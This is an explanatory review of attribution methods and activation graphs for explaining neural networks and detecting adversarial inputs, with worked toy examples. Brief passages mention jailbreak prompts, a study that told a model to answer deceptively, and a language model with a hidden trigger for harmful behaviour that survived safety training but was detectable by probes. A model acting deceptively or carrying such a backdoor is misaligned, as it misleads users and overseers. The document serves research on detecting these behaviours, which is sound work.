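# Attribution methods and activation graphs for explaining neural networks, and their reliability under adversarial attack

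## Networks, adversarial inputs and what an explanation claims

Attribution methods and activation graphs are tools for explaining what a neural network computed on one input. An attribution method gives each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, a score for how much it contributed to the output. An activation graph shows one run of the network, with the units as nodes and weighted links between them. A change to the input that a person would barely notice can completely change a network's answer, and researchers have used both tools to study this well-known weakness. Language models have a related weakness, since some prompts get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse.

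A score or graph that identified the part responsible would help in repairing or guarding the network, but researchers dispute whether existing ones do this. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) shows the results of nine popular attribution methods for one photograph of a bird. The nine maps of "important" pixels differ a good deal, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

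### From pixels to a label

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) attacks an image classifier and then tries to repair it. The classifier is a ResNet18, a network with 18 layers of weights, and it sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network takes in 3,072 numbers. It classifies 87.94% of unaltered photographs correctly.

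The numbers pass through the layers in order. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. What comes out is the unit's activation. For a whole layer, leaving out some added constants,

a_l = σ(W_l a_{l−1}),

where a_{l−1} is the list of activations from the layer before, W_l is the table of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, and after that they are the same for every photograph. The activations are different for each one.

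The usual choice for σ is the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit receives the activations 2 and 1 and has weights 0.5 and −3. The sum is −2, so the activation is 0 and the unit passes nothing on. If a slightly different photograph lowers the second activation from 1 to 0.2, the sum becomes 0.4 and the unit is active. Each input therefore switches on its own subset of units, which is why a graph of the active ones might tell inputs apart at all. (Most layers in an image network are convolutional: one small set of weights slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations, called a channel.)

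The last layer has ten units, one per class, and their raw values are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the largest logit is the network's prediction.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the photograph. If the slope of the cat logit for some red value is 4, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the cat logit by about 0.04. This is an approximation because the slope is only accurate close to the original photograph. Many attribution methods start from these slopes and treat a steep one as a sign of importance. Many attacks also start from them, using them to decide which way to change each pixel.

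ResNet18 also has a feature that causes trouble for graphs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had noticed that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse, even on its own training data. On the ImageNet collection their plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.54%, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. The extra layers could in principle have copied their input forward unchanged, but training did not find that solution. The remedy was to group layers into residual blocks and add each block's input to its output:

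y = x + F(x).

In this formula, x is the block's input, not the photograph, and F is the layers inside the block, of which ResNet18 has two. The skip connection carries x directly to the addition, which is followed by another ReLU. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. ResNet18 has eight of these blocks, and each one's output combines x with F(x), so a graph with one node per block cannot separate their contributions.

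A neural network is already a graph, with units as nodes and weights as links. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (Gebhart, 2017) compared the graphs that different inputs induce in the same network, and later work on activation graphs follows that idea. These graphs represent the network's own computation on an ordinary picture or prompt. In machine learning, "graph" also commonly refers to data with a graph structure, such as a molecule or a social network, which graph neural networks are built to take as input. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) combines the two uses. It records a run of the image classifier under study as a graph, then gives that graph to a graph neural network, which sorts it as clean or attacked.

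### Adversarial examples and jailbreak prompts

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that a network misclassifies, where x is an input the network classifies correctly and δ is a small, deliberate change. The attacker must keep the size of δ, written ‖δ‖, within a limit ε, because an unlimited change could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship, and "ship" would then be the correct answer.

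Two norms are common measures of that size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds a faint haze with an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.66. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 adds a bright dot, for which both norms are 1. The dot is therefore a larger change than the haze by the L-infinity norm but a smaller one by the L2 norm.

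Even a faint haze over an image can change a logit substantially, because the effects of many small changes add up. If the slopes of the logit have an average size of 0.1, then moving each of the 3,072 input numbers by 0.03 in the direction that helps the attack changes the logit by roughly 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 9, as long as the slopes stay constant along the way.

The perturbation limit ε varies widely between papers. Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, allowed changes of 5 or 10% in the L-infinity norm for most of their attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan allowed up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call relatively strong. A change of nearly a third of the range is easy to see, and a detector that catches it may well miss a fainter one.

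Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Six attacks come up again and again:

| Attack | Access | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | White-box | One step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient |
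| PGD (projected gradient descent) | White-box | Many small gradient steps, kept within the limit |
| Carlini-Wagner | White-box | Optimisation for a very small change, usually in the L2 norm |
| DeepFool | White-box | Search for a short way across the nearest boundary between classes |
| Square | Black-box | Random search with square patches |
| AutoAttack | Both | A fixed battery of several attacks, Square among them |

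Ben Hmida and Khan ran only one attack in the AutoAttack battery, a variant of PGD called APGD-DLR, but label it "Auto-Attack" in some of their results.

Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues report that the ResNet18's accuracy dropped from 87.94% to 11.08% under FGSM, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. It dropped to 4.14% under Square, an attack that uses no gradients.

A language model takes in text split into pieces called tokens and produces a logit for every token that could come next. A jailbreak prompt is written to make such a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Jailbreak prompts loosely resemble adversarial examples, but no ε limits the attacker, who can wrap the request in an invented story. There is also no correct label, so somebody has to judge whether the reply counts as compliance. A jailbreak prompt usually has no clean original to compare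 it with, as an attacked photograph does pixel by pixel, and the investigator must decide which harmless or refused prompt to use instead.

### Description, detection and cause

Suppose a paper reports that attacked photographs activate different parts of a network than clean ones do. This finding only describes a difference in internal activity. A detector needs that difference to be regular enough to flag individual attacked inputs. A causal explanation makes the stronger claim that changing the named part would change the output.

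Papers often conflate describing how a network responds to an attack, detecting the attack and explaining why the network is vulnerable. The abstract of *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob, 2022) states that clean and attacked inputs produce different graphs, that the links whose weights grew least during training can be used to detect attacks, and that these same links are "a source of adversarial vulnerability". The experiments support the first two claims. The paper then treats the detector's success as validating the whole hypothesis, which seems premature. If those links make the network vulnerable, removing them should make it harder to fool. An appendix gives a theoretical argument in that direction, but the paper leaves the study of pruning and robustness to future work.

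Detectors at least have agreed measures. Sensitivity is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of clean inputs that it lets through. Neither is enough on its own. One detector that Nwaigwe and colleagues built for Carlini-Wagner attacks on the image network VGG19 had a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of 0%, because it classified every input as clean.

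Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks the threshold above which an input counts as attacked. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On house-number photographs with the same network and attack, Nwaigwe and colleagues tested another quantity from their graphs, the number of links leaving each node minus the number entering it. One detector using it caught only 29.68% of attacked inputs, but a different statistical test of the same quantity reached an AUROC of 94.57%, so a detector can fail even when the graphs of attacked and clean inputs differ.

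A high AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector is in practice. In one set of tests by Ben Hmida and Khan, AUROC was 99.45% for FGSM and 99.68% for APGD-DLR. With the threshold set so that 1% of clean inputs raised a false alarm, the detectors caught 91% of the FGSM attacks and 89% of the APGD-DLR attacks, so the attack with the higher AUROC was caught less often. When attacks are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. If one input in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 inputs yield about 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. Ben Hmida and Khan did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector.

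None of this shows what causes the wrong answer. The change δ alters activations in the early layers, and the effects spread through the rest of the network. A unit in a deep layer may change whenever the label does because δ affects both, even if the unit has no effect on the label.

Huang and Chang (2025) give an example of this, though without an attack, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in a picture. This type of network cuts the picture into patches and keeps a list of activations, again called a token, for each patch. An extra token, named CLS, collects information from the others and supplies the answer. In the final layers, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could read the total count from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, so the activations differed enough to detect the count.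 Huang and Chang then copied such a token from a run on a picture with two objects into a run on a picture with one. The network's answer was still "one". They tentatively suggest that by this depth the object tokens no longer feed into the CLS token. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object tokens, but copying one across flipped the answer.

The separation can be less sharp in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe that reads truth from the model's activations. Removing internal features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's output was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped between 13% and 27%, depending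 on how many were removed. The features the probe weighted heavily had some effect, but its weights were a poor guide to what drove the answers.

Descriptive methods are still useful, and they often supply the targets for later interventions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The survey also describes a language model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, but probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%.

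Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusals to explain the difference. If certain activations predict that a model will refuse, this shows only that refusal can be read from them. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence that they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but it doesn't prove that they are *the* refusal mechanism or show anything about new jailbreaks. After a successful attack, people usually want to know what change inside the model would have made it refuse that particular prompt. An experimenter can test this by running the same prompt again with one activation altered. The answer holds for that run, but Joshi and colleagues warn that extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the network's internal parts affect one another.

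## How attribution methods assign scores

Attribution methods usually start from the logit of one class and divide the credit for it among the parts of the input, so a CIFAR-10 photograph gets 3,072 scores. Methods can disagree even about a network with one input and one hidden unit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this one as a test case:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

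When x is between 0 and 1, the output equals x. When x is above 1, the hidden unit, ReLU(1 − x), switches off and the output stays at 1, an effect called saturation. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. How much of this increase should an attribution method credit to x?

### Gradient times input

The cheapest method multiplies each input by its slope:

score_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

Gradient × input multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to that input. It needs only the input and one backward pass through the network. Suppose a network outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, where the slope is 0. At x = 2, gradient × input gives x a score of 2 × 0 = 0. Occlusion, which replaces part of the input with a reference value and records how far the output falls, gives x a score of 1 if the reference value is 0.

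The gradient is correct, since a small change to x around 2 does not change the output. But it is a poor guide to the whole contribution of x, because the output increases only as x goes from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at many noisy copies of the input, helps only a little. With noise of standard deviation 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.16.

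Gradient times input doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it implicitly uses zero, since an input of 0 always scores 0. In a ReLU network without biases (the added constants omitted from the earlier formula for a layer), the scores add up to f(x). With biases, they may not. For example, the test network has two biases, and its only score is 0 although its output is 1.

### Integrated gradients

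Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to average the slope over the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral runs along the straight line between the baseline and x. In the test network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as occlusion gives. For a real network, a program samples the slope at a limited number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. With a baseline of zero, a single sample at x gives the same score as gradient times input.

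The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. At each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each input's slope times its step, and these changes add up to f(x) − f(x′) over the whole line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A score of −0.3 means that the method attributes a 0.3 decrease in the output to that input.

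However, the scores depend on the baseline, which the user chooses. If the baseline is 0.5, x gets a score of 0.5. If the baseline is 1, x gets a score of 0, because the output is the same at 1 and at 2.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black picture as the baseline. A black pixel then scores exactly 0, even if the network relies on its being dark. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey and taxonomy of these methods, consider the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred picture or the average of the training set. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most features' scores for the same model and picture. For an attacked photograph, the clean original can also serve as the baseline, and the scores then add up to the change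 the attack made to the logit.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, properties that they argued any good method should have. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for an input if it alone differs from the baseline and the output changes. Gradients fail this in the test network. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. Many paths from x′ to x give scores that satisfy both axioms and completeness. Among single-path methods, only integrated gradients, which follows the straight line, also guarantees equal scores for two interchangeable inputs with equal values. This makes it a natural choice within that class, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods in advance.

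### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the layers without following a path through input space. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to f(x). LRP divides this relevance among the units of the layer below, then repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

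Let z_ij = a_i w_ij be the amount that unit i contributes to the sum inside unit j, and let z_j be that whole sum, bias included. The ε-rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] · R_j.

The small constant ε keeps the fraction from exploding when z_j is close to zero. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j [α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻] · R_j.

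Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, z_ij⁻ is the size of the contribution if it is negative and 0 otherwise, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ are their totals, again including the bias. Users normally set α − β = 1. If a unit has contributions of both signs, its shares then add up to its relevance.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 4, 1 and −3. The rules divide the relevance like this:

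| Rule | Share for 4 | Share for 1 | Share for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε close to 0 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 |

Each row adds up to 2. Over the whole network, the scores therefore add up to f(x), apart from what the biases and ε absorb. LRP has no baseline for the user to set.

Some users apply different rules to different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the ε-rule to the final, fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers below it.

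At x = 2, the hidden unit in the test network has an activation of 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. Both rules therefore assign all the relevance to the bias and none to x. LRP fails here in the same way as the gradient, although Sundararajan and colleagues list it among the methods that overcome saturation.

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. An active ReLU unit has an activation equal to its sum z_j, so dividing by z_j cancels the activation and leaves only the weights, which are what ordinary backpropagation uses. Sarpong and Commey limit the result to networks without biases, but the cancellation also works with biases if the denominator includes them, as it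 does in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021).

The αβ-rule instead violates implementation invariance, because its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, f(x) also equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1) for every x. At x = 2, these three hidden units have activations of 2, 0 and 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count, so the first unit receives all the relevance and passes it to x, giving x a score of 1, whereas its score in the original network was 0.

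DeepLIFT, a close relative of LRP, records the activations for both the input and a baseline, then propagates the differences between them. In the original test network, moving x from 0 to 2 lowers the sum inside the hidden unit from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the average slope over that change, (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, instead of the slope at x. The score of x is 2 × (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 1, where the two factors of −1 are the weights. DeepLIFT's scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), like those of integrated gradients.

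### Shapley values

The bias of 1 inside the test network received no score from integrated gradients because it is a constant. If it becomes a second input c, the network computes

m(x, c) = c − ReLU(c − x),

which is the smaller of x and c. At x = 2 and c = 1 the output is still 1. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, neither input raises the output alone, and all of the 1 comes from having both.

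The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, was designed for such cases. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds on arrival:

score_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here d is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i. For m, whichever input arrives second adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each scores 1/2. Integrated gradients give x a score of 0 and c a score of 1, because x is larger than c along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so only c limits the output. Occlusion gives each input 1, for a total of 2, which counts their joint effect twice.

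Sundararajan and colleagues discussed this function and called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Both satisfy completeness and give equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. They differ in whether x gets credit for being present when it was never the limiting input.

Shapley values also need a definition of an absent input. Methods usually replace it with a baseline value or with values from other examples. With a fixed baseline x′, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Replacement can produce inputs that never occur, such as a face with sky-blue patches for eyes. The alternative is to average over the values that are plausible given the inputs still present, which requires a good model of the data. Sarpong and Commey describe an open dispute over the two definitions. Janzing and colleagues hold that averaging over plausible values confuses association with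 causation, while Aas and colleagues argue that replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur in real data.

Calculating exact Shapley values for d inputs takes 2^d evaluations of the network, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP instead evaluates the network on a sample of the possible subsets of inputs and fits a weighted linear model to the results. For photographs, users usually group the pixels into a few dozen patches first.

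### Grad-CAM and scores for internal units

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image by way of an internal layer, usually the last convolutional one. For each channel k of that layer it averages the slope of the class logit over all positions. It then uses these averages as weights:

w_k = average over positions of ∂f/∂A_k, map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k),

where A_k is the channel's grid of activations. The result is a coarse heat map, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. In a ResNet-50 with the usual input size the grid has only 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM needs no baseline, and its scores have no fixed total because the last step deletes everything negative.

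Averaging the slopes can also give a cell's score the wrong sign. Suppose a channel has two cells with activations 2 and 0 and slopes −1 and 3. The average slope is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the first cell a score of 2, although raising its activation would lower the logit. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own slope and gives that cell −2.

The other methods can score internal units in much the same way. For a hidden unit, gradient times input multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Attribution patching in language models uses a similar product to approximate the effects of interventions. LRP computes scores for internal units before it reaches the inputs. If no relevance is lost to biases or ε, the relevances in each layer add up to the class score, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains for a text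 classifier. Some activation graphs derive their link weights from these relevances. Conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units. It counts only the part of each input's effect that flows through the chosen unit, and the conductances of a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values can also be calculated with units as the players.

The hidden unit of the test network shows how much these scores can differ. At x = 2 its activation is 0, so its activation times slope and its LRP relevance are both 0, but its conductance is 1. Setting the activation to zero changes nothing because it is already zero, whereas resetting it to its baseline value of 1 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Only a comparison with another run can show that this output depends on the unit being off.

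The table lists the scores for both small networks, with all baselines at 0:

| Method | Baseline | Scores add up to | Score of x in f | Scores of x and c in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zero, implicitly | f(x), if ReLU only and no biases | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | User's choice | f(x) − f(x′) | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| LRP, ε-rule | None to set | f(x), less losses to biases and ε | 0 | 0 and 1 |
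| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | None to set | f(x), less losses to biases and ε | 0 or 1, depending on wiring | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT | User's choice | f(x) − f(x′) | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Shapley values | User's choice | f(x) − f(x′) | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Occlusion | User's choice | No fixed total | 1 | 1 and 1 |

### Backward rules that ignore the later layers

Some backward rules have a more serious defect than a debatable way of sharing credit, in that their attribution maps depend little on the trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple check, which is to replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and see whether the map changes. Guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients on the way back, failed this check. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2020) found the same failure in most of the modified backpropagation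 rules they tried and explained much of it mathematically.

The LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 multiplies the relevances of each layer by a table of shares, none of which is negative. Going from the output to the pixels means multiplying by one such table after another. Suppose each layer has two units. Every table sends 70% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and it splits the second unit's relevance 40% to 60%. Now compare an explanation that starts with all the relevance on the first unit, for "cat", with one that starts on the second, for "dog":

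| Layers passed | First unit's share, starting from "cat" | First unit's share, starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |

After five layers the difference is about 0.002. Each table mixes the two starting points further, and without negative numbers later tables cannot separate them again. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. Once the product is close to rank 1, the last layers, which determine the predicted class, can change only the scale or sign of the map, and the scale disappears when software normalises the colours. Convolutional layers slow this process because each unit is connected only to nearby positions.

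Sixt and colleagues tested a small six-layer network on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 200 images. They passed pairs of random relevance vectors down through the network from the last layer and measured the cosine similarity within each pair, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every rule except DeepLIFT and the basic ε-rule (without ε). With α = 1 and β = 0, the median was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. The rules that reached 0.99 also produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. For one photograph on VGG-16, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked practically the same.

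The setting α = 2, β = 1, the most common one with a negative part, also failed. With α = 5 and β = 4, the alignment was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, so the skip connections did not prevent it. Even larger values avoided the problem but gave noisy maps. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop use the α = 1, β = 0 rule or an equivalent, so they necessarily failed as that rule did. PatternNet, which replaces the weights with estimates of the signal in the data, and PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by those estimates, also failed in the tests. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution must always fail. Guided backpropagation, Deconvnet and RectGrad failed as well, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they apply an extra ReLU to the gradient.

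DeepLIFT did not fail because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, it failed like the others. The basic ε-rule did not fail either, because it amounts to gradient times input. The argument does not apply to integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which use true gradients, or to occlusion and KernelSHAP, which only query the network.

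Other researchers had already noticed that some of these maps hardly depended on the class and had proposed fixes. One fix used the ε-rule for the final dense layers and the αβ-rule for the layers below them, much as in the tissue study. On VGG-16, this let the final layers brighten or dim whole areas of the map but not change its details, and on ResNet-50 it did not help. Another fix subtracted the map for all other classes, which made the result depend more on the class but did not remove the underlying convergence.

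Later work has largely confirmed the result. In their 2025 review, Deng and colleagues conclude that every method with non-negative backward matrices fails to respond properly to the output and to the later weights, and they suggest giving such methods low priority. They also report a newer criticism of Deep Taylor decomposition, which is that it reduces to gradient times input with constant baselines and can be made to yield arbitrary scores with baselines that depend on the input. Sarpong and Commey mark LRP as passing the randomisation check, but they list evidence only for the ε-rule, which does not show that the αβ-rule passes.

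*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the randomisation check on newer networks. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, maps from the αβ-rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after all layers had received random weights, the highest of any method tested. Yet the routes along which relevance travels through the network changed almost as much as they do between two random networks. Information about the weights is therefore present during the calculation but is lost when the contributions of many routes merge into one number per pixel, so the map itself still fails the check. Maps from the ε-rule also remained correlated with the originals, at 0.341 on VGG-16. Multiplying by the input may be partly responsible, since it adds the outlines of the picture to any map.

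### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Attribution methods often disagree, even when nobody has tampered with the input. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Deng and colleagues take disagreement between methods as a sign that some must be unfaithful, because they assume that only one attribution can be truly faithful. Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption and argue that most disagreements come from five choices that users rarely report: what counts as an absent feature, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to conserve when propagating scores backward through the network. Which of two methods is right therefore usually depends on the question the user had in mind. They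 recommend treating a difference as substantive only after checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, use the same baseline and definition of absence, and have small enough approximation errors.

The small networks partly support each side. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit for m(2, 1) differently because they measure different things, and neither is mistaken. But a rule is unacceptable, whatever it is meant to measure, if it gives x a score of 0 or 1 depending on how the same function is wired, or if it barely distinguishes a cat from a spaniel.

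Theory can eliminate such rules, but it does not determine which of the remaining ones is best. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng et al., 2023) splits the output into effects of single inputs and joint effects of several. It requires a method to account for every effect and to divide each one fully among only the inputs involved. Six of the fourteen methods meet these requirements: integrated gradients, a variant of it that averages over many baselines, two versions of DeepLIFT, Shapley values, and Deep SHAP, which is a fast approximation of Shapley values. The eight that do not include LRP, occlusion, gradient times input and Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores for m even though both meet the requirements. The 2025 review lists one of the two DeepLIFT versions as violating a different set of axioms.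 Deng and colleagues accept that their tests can show that a method is unfaithful but not that it is faithful.

Benchmarks face a similar difficulty. *Playing the Network Backward* compared methods on ViT-B/16 with 565 photographs in which the outline of the main object is known. One measure is how much of the attribution falls inside the outline. Another, pixel flipping, alters the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the output, which should fall quickly if the scores identify what the network relies on. The study's own method is a modified αβ-rule that concentrates relevance on the strongest routes. For the results below, each method with adjustable settings used those that located objects best on separate images, while the plain αβ-rule kept its standard ones:

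| Method | Attribution inside the object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping, first 20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 |
| LRP-γ (extra weight for positive contributions) | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to transformers) | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Modified αβ-rule | 0.711 | 7.48 |

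The method that locates the object best does worse on pixel flipping than four of the other six methods. With settings chosen for pixel flipping instead, its score improved to 6.78, still behind both LRP-γ and AttnLRP. Similarly, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the modified rule was best at location, while other LRP rules were best at pixel flipping. A network may well use the water around a boat to recognise the boat, so a map that stays inside the boat's outline can leave out part of what the network used.

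Pixel flipping also has a weakness, because an image with altered pixels may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this by retraining the network after removing the highest-scoring pixels. Sixt and colleagues note that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on this test, both worse than removing pixels at random, even though only guided backpropagation ignores the later layers.

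Stability is also hard to interpret. In the ViT-B/16 comparison, the plain αβ-rule's maps changed least when the researchers perturbed the input slightly. They also kept the most structure when the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, so they may be stable at least partly because they depend little on the trained weights.

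## How an activation graph is built

An attribution map reduces a run of the network to one number per pixel and leaves out the route by which each pixel affected the output. An activation graph is an attempt to keep that route. Most versions follow the same six steps:

1. Run the network on the input.
2. Record the activations.
3. Choose the nodes, which may be single units or whole channels.
4. Weight the links between them.
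5. Prune the graph, which means deleting most of its links or nodes by some criterion.
6. Summarise what remains, so that a program can compare graphs from different inputs.

*Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton, 2019) distinguishes an activation graph from a static graph, whose links carry only the trained weights. The choices in steps 3 to 6 affect how clearly an activation graph shows the difference between two inputs.

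### Three rules for the links

The earliest of the three rules weights the link from unit u to unit v in the next layer by the size of u's contribution to v:

link weight = |a_u × W_vu|.

Gebhart used this rule in 2017, and Goibert and colleagues later adopted it. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton justify the absolute value by arguing that strong suppression matters as much to a classification as strong activation, and that only values close to zero are negligible.

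A small example shows the drawback. Unit C receives links from units A and B, with weights 0.3 and −1. On a first input, A and B have activations of 2 and 0.5, so they contribute 0.6 and −0.5. The sum is 0.1, and C fires. On a second input, their activations are 1.6 and 0.9, so they contribute 0.48 and −0.9. The sum is −0.42, and C stays at 0.

In the graph, the two link weights go from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.48 and 0.9. Their total rises from 1.1 to 1.38, although C has switched off. The minus sign on B's contribution decided the outcome, and the graph omits it. If the network's weights had been −0.3 and 1 instead, the second input would have produced the same two link weights, but the signed contributions would have summed to +0.42 and C would have fired.

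A graph of the whole network still contains the outcome, in the next layer. C's activation multiplies the weight of every link that leaves C, so those links all have a weight of 0 on the second input. A graph of this layer alone doesn't include those links.

Nwaigwe and colleagues instead weight each link by the LRP relevance that passes along it, using the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. (Their text gives α as 10⁻⁷ and ε as 2, but these values are evidently swapped.) Suppose C has relevance r on the first input. A supplies all of the positive contribution and B all of the negative, so the link from A carries 2r and the link from B carries −r. On the second input, C has an activation of 0 and receives no relevance, so both links carry 0.

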